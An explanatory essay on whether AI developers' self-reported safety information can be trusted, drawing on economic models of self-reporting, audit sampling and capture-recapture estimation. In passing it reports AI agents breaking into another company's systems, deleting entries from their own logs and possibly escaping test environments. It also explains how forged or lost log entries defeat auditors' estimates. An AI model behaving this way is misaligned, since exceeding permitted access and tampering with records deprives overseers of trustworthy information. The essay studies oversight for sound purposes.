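# Can AI developers' self-reported safety information be trusted without verification?

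## What AI developers report about safety, and what it means to trust it

A firm self-reports when it supplies information about its own conduct, products or accidents, whether or not a law requires it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, self-report. They write the policies that set out which dangers they test for, grade their own models against those policies, and often decide which accidents the public hears about. Outsiders can do little to verify these reports, that is, to check them against evidence the developer does not control.

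Other industries have relied on self-reports for decades. Factories measure their own pollution, employers count their own injured workers and companies prepare their own accounts. Researchers have compared many of these reports with independent records, so there is evidence on when they are true. The AI record is much shorter, beginning in September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

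### The four documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR compared the twelve existing frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for models in use. Nine define capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

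An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can change it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Under the latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes and the board approves them. Anyone can read a framework, but only the company knows whether its staff follow it. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its main procedures.

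A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Its readers include customers, researchers and journalists. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published a system card and a shorter summary. In the summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI defined the levels and decided which one Astra had reached, though the result was unflattering. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, readers of such public material usually cannot learn the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds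 in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

A risk report is a developer's periodic argument that its models pose a stated level of risk. A system card covers one model at its release, while Anthropic's risk reports cover all its publicly deployed models together, plus any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic published the first under its current policy in February 2026, and the policy calls for a new one every three to six months. The company's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the safety officer then approve it and pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The public version omits material that Anthropic holds back for legal, commercial,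 safety or privacy reasons, and the February report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "redacted". Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, so outside readers can see where material is missing.

An incident report is a developer's account of a particular harmful or dangerous event, given to a regulator, an affected party or the public. OpenAI's legal-compliance policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists the ways the company may learn of an incident: automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. OpenAI then analyses whether the law requires it to report the incident. In September 2026, after its models had broken into systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI added a voluntary procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag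 a case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve; complex ones take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision about disclosure can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company. The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is widest for incident reports, because the developer may be the only party that knows an incident occurred.

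Models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases, raise the same problem. Without access to those models and the systems around them, outsiders can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to disclose, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. Governments often lack this access too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with aviation regulators, who may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with financial regulators, who have privileged access to new products. In November 2026, however, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessments inside the company. All four are third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test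 a developer's models or review its safety claims.

### Five ways a self-report can fail

Whether to trust a self-report involves several questions, which can have different answers. The examples below involving a developer called Norvane are invented.

A report is accurate if its claims are true. Norvane writes that its model refused 98% of requests for help with weapons, but the refusal rate in its own test logs is 81%.

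A report is complete if it includes everything it should. Norvane runs six safety tests and publishes only the four that went well, so its report is incomplete even though every figure in it is correct.

Information is timely if it arrives while readers can still use it. Suppose Norvane's model breaks into a customer's server in March, and Norvane publishes a full and truthful account in November. By then, hundreds of other customers have installed the same model.

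Real risk reports have a milder form of this problem built in. Each describes the situation on a "coverage date", which under Anthropic's policy may be up to 30 days before publication. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the August 2026 report had a coverage date of July 15, before the model Opus 5 was released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

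A claim is precise if it is specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong. Norvane states that its safeguards "meaningfully reduce" misuse, and no number of misuse cases could contradict that. A real example comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's own policy, which set a threshold at the point where AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out wording that needed clarifying, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this phrase could mean either a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily produce twice the progress, so Anthropic could have passed the threshold on one reading and stayed below it on the other. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

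Knowledge is whether the company itself knew the facts. Norvane reports that none of its AI agents has ever left its test environment. Everyone at Norvane believes this, but the company keeps no record of the agents' network traffic and would not have noticed an escape. Real developers acknowledge similar limits on their knowledge. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

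All of these failures can happen without any intent to deceive, although a dishonest firm could produce most of them on purpose. They need different remedies. An auditor who compares published figures with the company's logs will find that Norvane's refusal rate is false, but would miss the escape, which wasn't logged. Heavier penalties for false statements might make Norvane correct the refusal rate, but they would do nothing about a vague figure.

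Correcting a safety report can also reveal that earlier readers had incomplete information. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The card's change log records an added warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Anyone who read the card before the update did not see this warning.

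From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a developer didn't know about a problem or was slow to report it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, presented six reports on behaviour the company had observed "in the last six months". Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October, about eleven months before publication. If OpenAI's staff discovered that incident only in the spring, both statements are correct, and much of the delay occurred because the company didn't know about it. If they knew sooner, the company was slow to report it, and its description of the period was also inaccurate.

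### Kinds of self-report

The value of a self-report also depends on why the firm made it. A mandatory self-report is required by law, usually in a fixed form and on a fixed date. In a voluntary self-disclosure, the firm tells a regulator about its own violation before the regulator finds it. In a self-assessment, the firm judges its own performance or risk. These categories overlap, because a law can require a self-assessment. The table gives examples from the United States.

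| | Mandatory self-report | Voluntary self-disclosure | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | A factory with a wastewater permit measures its discharges and files the results | A factory tells the Environmental Protection Agency about an illegal discharge that no inspector has noticed | A chemical plant estimates how far the damage from its worst possible leak would spread |
| Workplace injuries | An employer keeps a log of recordable injuries and illnesses | An employer tells the safety regulator that it left injuries off the log | An employer in a government recognition scheme evaluates its own safety programme each year |
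| Finance | A listed company files annual accounts | A company tells prosecutors about bribes that its staff paid | Managers judge whether the company's controls against accounting errors work |

AI developers produce all three kinds. The closest AI parallel to voluntary self-disclosure dates from October 2024, when Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of a framework it had written itself. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and a model tested without them may look weaker than it is. Anthropic made the disclosure to the public, and no regulator was involved. It also concluded that every lapse posed minimal risk, which is much harder for an outsider to check than a three-day delay.

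Much of what developers publish about safety is judgement. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has reached a risk threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such a judgement can be sincere and well informed, but an inspector has less to test than with a meter reading.

Recent laws make part of this reporting mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and OpenAI's compliance policy provides for reporting what the law calls critical safety incidents. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal use of AI, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines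 for reporting security breaches and serious harm. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes AI agents filling a German wiki, an incident that fits neither category cleanly.

### What other industries can and cannot show

Pollution, workplace injuries and finance are useful comparisons because in each case the firm holds the facts, an unfavorable report can lose it money or damage its reputation, and the regulator cannot watch everything. These fields also have a second source of evidence, which AI mostly lacks. Air monitors measure what a smokestack emits, hospitals treat workers whose injuries may be missing from the employer's log, and auditors or bankruptcy courts eventually go through the accounts.

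The comparison has limits, starting with units of measurement. A tonne of sulphur dioxide is the same at every power plant. Injury logs leave some room for argument about what counts, and accounting standards leave more, but both rest on long-established definitions. AI developers mostly describe danger in words. OpenAI's middle tier for cyber risk, for example, covers a model that gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", meaning a large gain in what they can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies also differ in how they define risk tiers and how often they test. As a result, two developers could truthfully report different risk levels for similar models.

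The small number of AI developers also makes it harder to spot unusual reports. Thousands of similar factories file similar reports, so a researcher can work out what is normal and notice a plant whose figures look odd. Twelve companies have published AI safety frameworks, and their models change from month to month. But a regulator could afford to examine every frontier developer closely, which it could never do for thousands of factories.

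The remaining difference is how established outside inspection is. US inspectors have visited factories and workplaces since the 1970s, and independent auditors have examined the accounts of listed American companies since the 1930s. In AI, Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment as "nascent" and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on private information. Because of these differences, the rate of false reporting among factories cannot be used to estimate the rate among AI companies. We can learn more from the older fields about the conditions under which reports became more or less accurate, such as the chance of an inspection or who paid the auditor.

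Researchers disagree about how much to trust what developers report. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has worked elsewhere. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is more trusting of reports on internal AI use. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can hold against them if a claim later proves false. That argument holds only if someone can discover that the claim was false.

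The evidence begins with economic theory on when it is in someone's interest to report truthfully, and with the mathematics of checking samples. It continues with experiments and with records of pollution, injuries and company accounts, including cases where self-reports proved accurate. The last part is evidence from AI, which consists of published documents, outside reviewers' findings, the history of incidents, and the laws that determine what anyone can check.

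## When reporting truthfully is in a firm's interest

Economists usually treat self-reporting as a choice between accepting a known penalty for breaking a rule and staying silent at the risk of a higher one. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how a regulator should set those penalties so that firms confess. Their basic model assumes that a firm knows what it has done and fears only the penalty, but real firms are often less sure of what they have done and fear other consequences too.

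### The reporting condition

In the model, each firm chooses whether to commit an act that harms other people. Every firm would gain from the act, some more than others. The regulator examines a firm with probability p, an examination always uncovers the truth, and a guilty firm then pays a penalty F. The act therefore costs pF on average, and a firm that weighs only money commits it if the gain is at least pF.

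Kaplow and Shavell then add an offer. A firm that admits the act pays a reduced penalty r, and the regulator does not examine it. Silence still costs pF on average, so a guilty firm reports if

r ≤ pF

The regulator does best by setting r equal to pF. Every guilty firm then reports, assuming firms tell the truth when the two costs are equal. Breaking the rule still costs pF, so the same firms break it as before. If r were higher, no firm would report. Lowering r would make breaking the rule cheaper without bringing in more reports, because every guilty firm already reports.

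Confessions also save the regulator effort. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule and the regulator examines a tenth of the firms that don't confess. That takes 100 examinations if no firm confesses, but only 80 if all 200 violators do, because only 800 firms remain. Those 80 firms are all innocent, but the regulator has to keep examining firms because violators confess only under the threat of examination.

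Finally, the offer removes risk. A firm that dislikes uncertainty would rather pay r for certain than risk paying F, even if r is slightly more than pF.

Malik (1993) independently reached a similar result in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, as Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge. The same comparison applies to accidents such as chemical spills, because a firm decides whether to report a spill only after it has happened.

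Firms can also admit to a less serious act than the one they committed. Kaplow and Shavell find that the regulator should then most often examine firms that admit nothing, less often examine those that admit minor acts, and never examine those that admit the worst acts. A regulator that stopped examining firms after any confession would give them a reason to admit only minor acts.

Honest reporting doesn't guarantee less harm. Under self-reporting, the regulator examines only firms that report no violation, so each firm that starts to comply adds to the number it has to examine. To limit this cost, the regulator may choose a lower p than it would without self-reporting. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, find that the effect on compliance depends on competition. If an examination costs the same whatever the size of the firm, self-reporting lowers compliance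 in industries with few competitors and raises it in industries with many. The pattern reverses if larger firms cost more to examine. Self-reporting still improves welfare in their model, because the savings outweigh the extra harm.

### A worked example

Norvane, the invented AI developer, discovers that it released a model without running a test that its safety framework requires. That breaches California's SB 53, which carries a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. If Norvane would be fined the maximum and the state has a 10% chance of finding out, staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000, so Norvane will report the breach if the state offers to settle for $95,000. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, show that the discount can be even smaller. In their example, with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection, a firm will confess if that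 reduces its fine to $99, and deterrence barely falls.

A company that confesses may face other costs too. It may have to repair the fault. Customers may sue and use the confession as evidence, or take their business elsewhere. Regulators may watch the company more closely for years. All of this can also follow if someone else exposes the violation, but that happens only with probability p, whereas a confession makes it certain. If these extra costs come to D after a confession and E after exposure, the condition becomes

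r + D ≤ p(F + E)

Suppose the state waives the penalty completely, but the news will cost Norvane $150,000 in lost business however it comes out. Reporting costs $150,000. Silence costs a tenth of $1.15 million, or $115,000, so Norvane stays silent even though a confession would carry no fine. Three changes could reverse this:

| Norvane's situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
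|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty cut to $95,000, no other costs | $95,000 | $100,000 | Report |
| Full waiver, $150,000 in lost business either way | $150,000 | $115,000 | Stay silent |
| The same, but the chance of discovery is 14% | $150,000 | $161,000 | Report |
| The same, but the penalty is $1.4 million | $150,000 | $155,000 | Report |
| The same, but exposure costs $600,000 in lost business | $150,000 | $160,000 | Report |

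Reporting truthfully and concealing a problem break even at a 13% chance of discovery, a penalty of $1.35 million, or a loss of $500,000 after exposure. For the loss to be that large, customers would have to punish a cover-up more than three times as heavily as a confession.

For a frontier developer, $150,000 is a very small loss. If the news would cost Norvane $10 million whether the firm reported it or was found out, and the chance of discovery stayed at 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $90 million, ninety times the SB 53 maximum, for reporting to be cheaper. A larger discount for reporting can't help, because firms that report already pay no penalty.

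The relevant p is also the company's own estimate of its chance of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some violators stay silent because they underestimate that chance, and others because they know their own case is unusually hard to detect. If only two people at Norvane know about the skipped test and neither will talk, Norvane may put p at 1%, whatever the industry average is.

A firm can also fix the problem and say nothing. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) assumes that inspectors cannot detect a violation once the firm has repaired it. Suppose Norvane can run the missing test and correct what it finds for $30,000, leaving no trace. Quiet repair costs $30,000, while repair and disclosure cost $30,000 plus r. Norvane therefore has no reason to disclose unless doing so brings some separate benefit. Quiet repair protects the public from the original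 fault, but it leaves Norvane's report incomplete, and other developers with the same fault learn nothing from the report.

In Stafford's model, the separate benefit of disclosure is less frequent inspection in future. The regulator keeps a list of suspect firms and inspects them more often than other firms (25% versus 5% in one illustration). A firm can get off the list by passing an inspection or by disclosing a violation. Firms that are not on the list never disclose if disclosure carries any fine, because they have nothing to gain.

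Stafford distinguishes inadvertent violations, such as a storage tank that leaks unnoticed, from deliberate ones, such as sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill. Firms get a reduced fine only for disclosing inadvertent violations, but the offer affects both kinds. Some firms start to violate deliberately, because they can now get off the list cheaply by disclosing an inadvertent violation. Others stop violating deliberately, because disclosing doesn't help them if an inspector then finds a deliberate violation. Each response occurs only within a small range of costs, and nobody knows how many real firms fall within those ranges.

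### The incentive not to look

A company can disclose only the problems it knows about, and what it knows depends partly on whether it chooses to investigate. The Coors Brewing Company did a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and learned that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department would never have known about the violations without the review, but after Coors disclosed the results, the department sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to show why firms hesitate to investigate themselves.

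In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm doesn't know what harm it is causing until it pays for an investigation. It then decides whether to fix what it has found. Investigating also makes the regulator more likely to find out about the harm, because it creates documents and gives employees something to report. In their example, the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting the harm if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it has not.

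In a hypothetical case, the harm is $300,000 and the penalty is $1 million. A firm that has looked and left the fault alone expects to pay $300,000. This equals the harm, so the firm will make any repair that costs less than the harm. But a firm that has not looked expects to pay only $150,000. If the repair costs $200,000, society gains when the firm looks and repairs, but the firm saves money by not looking. If the repair costs $500,000, it isn't worth doing, and looking would only double the firm's expected penalty. In both cases the firm has a reason not to look, even if the investigation is free.

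The penalty should be $1 million if a firm has investigated and $2 million if it hasn't. Either way, the firm then expects to pay $300,000, so investigating carries no extra risk. Doubling the penalty for everyone would also make a firm that hasn't investigated expect to pay $300,000, as it should, but would raise the expected penalty for a firm that has investigated to $600,000. That would make investigating riskier and could push the firm into repairs that cost more than the harm.

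Regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked for its own violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using signs that regulators can see. If an internal document led the regulator to the violation, the firm had probably investigated, and the penalty should be lower. A regulator could also add a penalty for any fault that the firm would have fixed had it known, to punish the firm for not knowing. Disclosure is also a sign that a firm has investigated, since otherwise it would have nothing genuine to disclose.

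Rewards for disclosure work in this model only if the disclosures are truthful. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might admit its lesser violations in the hope that the regulator will then leave the serious ones alone. A firm that has never investigated might invent a moderate violation for the same purpose. Such reports could satisfy r ≤ pF and still omit the most serious violations.

The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of whether firms are looking for problems. In Stafford's model, a higher fine for undisclosed accidents can lead firms to audit more, repair more and disclose less. The theory also makes it harder to tell why a firm lacks certain information. Norvane's failure to log its agents' network traffic may have been an oversight, or Norvane may not have wanted to know what a log would show, and an outsider could not tell which from the missing records.

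### When readers treat silence as bad news

A firm may also report because it expects customers and investors to assume the worst if it doesn't. Grossman and Milgrom made this argument in separate articles in 1981, and economists call the effect unravelling.

Developers can gain by publishing their safety figures even when no law requires it. Suppose five developers have models that refuse 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of dangerous requests. Each developer knows its own figure, and anyone can check a figure once it is published. If none publishes, customers assume each model refuses the average, 70%. The two best developers therefore gain by publishing, which leaves three with an average of 60%. The developer at 70% then gains by publishing, which leaves two with an average of 55%, so the developer at 60% publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the last developer's figure is 50%, even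 though it has published nothing.

The argument holds only if readers are suspicious of what a seller leaves out. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A wary customer would wonder which comparisons the salesman left out.

Unravelling fails if readers can't check the statements. The developer at 50% can then publish a figure of 90%, and customers have no reason to believe any developer's figure, even a true one. Dye (1986) explains in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that most theories that conclude in favour of full disclosure concern credible announcements. Dye defends this assumption for company managers on the grounds that they learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets. An auditor can inspect a budget more easily than a developer's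 judgement that a risk is "low".

It also fails if readers can't tell whether the firm has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting earnings, such as earnings forecasts. A manager with bad news can stay silent because investors can't distinguish him from a manager who has no news.

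To see how, suppose there are ten developers instead of five, with two at each refusal rate. Only one of each pair has run the test, and customers cannot tell which. The five untested models average 70%. If the tested developers at 50% and 60% also stay silent, the seven silent developers average about 66%, which is higher than either of those two could report by publishing. The tested developer at 70% still gains by publishing, so the process stops there. Customers see three good results, while the two poor ones stay hidden among the five developers that never ran the test.

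If customers learned which developers had run the test, those two could no longer pass as developers that hadn't. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A rule that made developers list every test they had run, without the results, might therefore lead them to disclose many of the results too. But *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) shows that if disclosure is expensive, a manager discloses only sufficiently good news, even when investors know that the manager is informed.

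This problem and the incentive not to test reinforce each other. If firms often have good reasons to avoid a test, readers will find it plausible that a silent firm never ran it, which makes silence safer for firms that ran it and disliked the result.

### Conditions that the evidence can test

Theory predicts that a firm will report honestly when it expects to lose more by staying silent than by admitting a problem, including through lawsuits and lost business after the admission. If this is right, reports should become more accurate when inspections become more likely, and offers of leniency should work best where inspectors are already active. Where discovery is unlikely, firms offered a complete waiver of penalties should still report mainly minor violations, since admitting these costs little. Studies of actual leniency programmes can show whether this happens.

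A firm must also have a reason to find out the truth. Companies are likely to investigate themselves more if the law limits how their findings can be used, or if it penalises ignorance. A rule that requires continuous measurement removes the choice of when to look, so the resulting reports should be more complete than those from firms that can choose.

Voluntary publication should work without penalties only if readers can check the claims and know which tests took place. Under those conditions, the firms that stay silent should be the ones with the worst results. When those conditions don't hold, published results should look better than those that firms withhold. Laboratory experiments can test these predictions directly, because the experimenter knows what each participant is hiding.

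Accurate reports from firms that could probably lie undetected would count against the simple model, though not necessarily against the idea that firms weigh costs. According to Stafford, many observers thought that American factories complied with environmental rules more than the rare inspections and small fines could explain. Harrington (1988) offered an explanation in which one failed inspection leads to many more. A factory that looks unusually honest may therefore be trying to stay among the firms that inspectors mostly leave alone.

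## What checking a sample of reports can and cannot detect

Whether a firm reports truthfully depends heavily on its chance of being caught. Regulators can rarely examine every record, so they use verification sampling, in which they check a fraction of the records and infer the quality of the rest. This works well when false records are common but poorly when there are only a few.

### How many records to check

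Suppose Norvane logs 10,000 sessions in which its AI agents worked for customers, and marks each session harmless or harmful. An auditor picks sessions at random and rereads them. If Norvane has wrongly marked a share d of the sessions harmless, each pick has a 1 − d chance of missing the bad ones. The chance that n picks all miss is (1 − d)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is

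1 − (1 − d)^n

If 2% of the sessions are bad, checking 149 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This number hardly depends on the length of the log, so a log of a million sessions with the same share of bad ones would also need 149 checks.

This formula is less exact when the sample is a large part of the log. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks countries' declarations of nuclear material, uses one that allows for this:

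n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of bad ones, and β is the chance of missing them all that the inspector is willing to accept. For Norvane's 10,000 sessions and a β of 5%, it gives these sample sizes:

| Bad sessions in the log | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 149 |
| 100 | 296 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 2 | 7,764 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If only one session were bad, an auditor who made only 149 checks would have a 1.5% chance of finding it. Nuclear inspectors rarely face that case, because they can work out a minimum for D. For example, a thief who needs ten containers' worth of material has to take it from at least ten containers. Harm from AI has no such minimum, since an agent that escapes from its test environment might do serious damage in one session.

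A sample with no bad records is easy to overrate. If 149 checks find no bad records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the sessions are bad, but that could still be almost 200 sessions.

Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in company audits, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of missing an error, and sample only from the others. Norvane's auditor might likewise read all 400 sessions in which an agent had permission to use the open internet. That is far less work than 9,500 random checks, but the auditor would miss an agent that got onto the internet without permission.

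Auditors also overlook errors in records they read. If Norvane's auditor recognises only half of the bad sessions, the chance of finding at least one in 149 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor needs 299 checks to reach 95% again. If there is only one bad session, an auditor who reads the entire log has a 50% chance of catching it. Missing half of the errors is realistic. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of the tax that individuals underreport. The IRS bases this estimate on a comparison with a hypothetical best examiner, and its officials don't know whether the figure is too high or too low.

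### Accuracy and completeness need different tests

Suppose Norvane also publishes a list of 25 incidents. An auditor can test the list's accuracy by comparing each entry with the logs. But all 25 entries may be true even if Norvane left off a 26th incident, and no sample drawn from the list can reveal the omission. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from independent evidence, such as customers' complaints or a cloud provider's network records, and check whether the incidents found there appear on Norvane's list.

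Sampling recorded items cannot uncover omitted ones, according to the PCAOB standard for financial auditors. To find sales that a company left out of its accounts, an auditor can instead sample shipping documents and look for the matching sales in the accounts. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor can look at what the company paid out later.

For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear material and facilities that countries had declared. In 1991 they uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that this approach had missed. The agency's board then affirmed that inspectors had to verify whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement that gave them access to more information and places.

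Independent evidence can also change what people report. American employers send the IRS a record of the wages they pay. GAO notes that taxpayers misreport about 1% of the income for which the IRS has substantial records from third parties, and about 55% of the income for which it has few or none. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so the records don't account for the whole difference. But a taxpayer who knows the IRS has a record of their income has little to gain by leaving it out.

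*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how completely AI companies disclose risks. It compared 1,901 incidents from three public databases with what the companies involved had told investors in their US securities filings before and after each one. In half of the incidents, the company had mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the kind involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

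These omissions aren't necessarily violations, because the filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors. The test was lenient in that a general warning about a type of harm counted as disclosure, even if the company never mentioned the incident.

A test like this can find only what its independent source contains. Two of the databases were the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's monitor groups news reports into incidents. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit events they have read about, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). An incident that no journalist heard about will probably be missing from both. The length of such a list also doesn't show how often incidents happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues public reports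 of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, so companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often.

### Estimating what is on neither list

Comparing two incomplete lists can give an idea of how much is missing from both. This method, called capture-recapture, is common in ecology. To estimate a population, researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Others have used the method to estimate how many workplace injuries employers left off their logs.

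Suppose a journalists' database lists 40 AI incidents and an insurer lists 30, with 12 in common. The journalists have caught 12 of the insurer's 30 incidents, or 40%. If they have also caught 40% of all incidents, the total is 100. In general,

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 are on neither.

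The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Publicity can easily make this assumption false. Suppose that 50 of the 100 incidents were widely reported. The journalists list 35 of those and 5 of the others, while the insurer lists 25 and 5. The lists are as long as before, but they now share about 18 incidents, because both consist mostly of widely reported ones. The formula then gives a total of 67, which is a third too low. Two databases that rely on the news are likely to produce this kind of undercount.

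Poor matching usually causes the opposite error. If a researcher fails to match 4 of the 12 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. This is a problem for AI incidents because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor define an incident slightly differently. The estimate also leaves out any incident that a company has hidden from everyone, since that incident cannot appear on either list.

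Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents' logs when the true number of actions was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and repeatedly shut down the components that passed on the log entries, while a separate ledger counted every action. The estimate combined the agents' own activity records, the servers' access logs, and the state the agents left the system in. Its 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data, and counting all of those as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90%.

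Without the third source, the record of the system's final state, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs. The shutdowns affected both kinds of log at the same moment, so the logs tended to lose the same actions.

Theodoro's simulations also show that the method can fail without warning. In one, when the logs lost a further fifth of the actions that left no trace in the final state, only 19% of the intervals contained the true total. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no reason to doubt them. When Theodoro forged a twentieth of the lines in all three logs, practically none of the intervals contained the true total. Agents have deleted entries from their own logs, so an auditor needs at least one record that neither the agent nor the developer can alter.

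### Choosing what to check

Suppose a regulator can check 100 of 1,000 reports. Of the 1,000, 100 come from firms that look risky, and 30 of those are false. The other 900 come from firms that look safe, and 45 of those are false. Checking all the reports from risky-looking firms catches 30 false ones, while checking 100 reports at random catches seven or eight on average.

The choice between random and targeted checks also affects how firms behave. Random checks give every firm the same 10% chance of an inspection. Targeting makes inspection certain for firms that look risky, but the others can lie without risking an inspection if they know how the regulator chooses. Every firm then has a reason to look safe, which may be easier than reducing its actual risks.

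A regulator can also choose which firms to inspect by their past behaviour, as in Harrington's model of repeat inspections. Suppose a rule costs Norvane $100,000 a year to follow and the fine for breaking it is $300,000. Each year the regulator inspects firms on its target list with a 25% chance and other firms with a 5% chance, the rates in Stafford's illustration. A firm caught breaking the rule goes on the list, and in this example it leaves only by passing an inspection. Even on the list, Norvane would expect to pay only $75,000 in fines for a year of violation, less than the $100,000 cost of compliance.

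Norvane still does better to comply while it is on the list. If it always breaks the rule, it eventually gets onto the list, stays there and pays an average of $75,000 a year. If it complies whenever it is on the list, it spends about 4 years there at $100,000 a year. It then spends about 20 years off the list before an inspector catches it again and it pays one fine. That comes to $700,000 over 24 years, or about $29,000 a year.

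The regulator makes two inspections in those 24 years. If it spread them evenly, Norvane would expect to pay $25,000 a year in fines and would never comply. The target list gets more compliance from the same number of inspections, but Norvane still breaks the rule in 20 of the 24 years. A firm's absence from the list is weak evidence that its reports are true.

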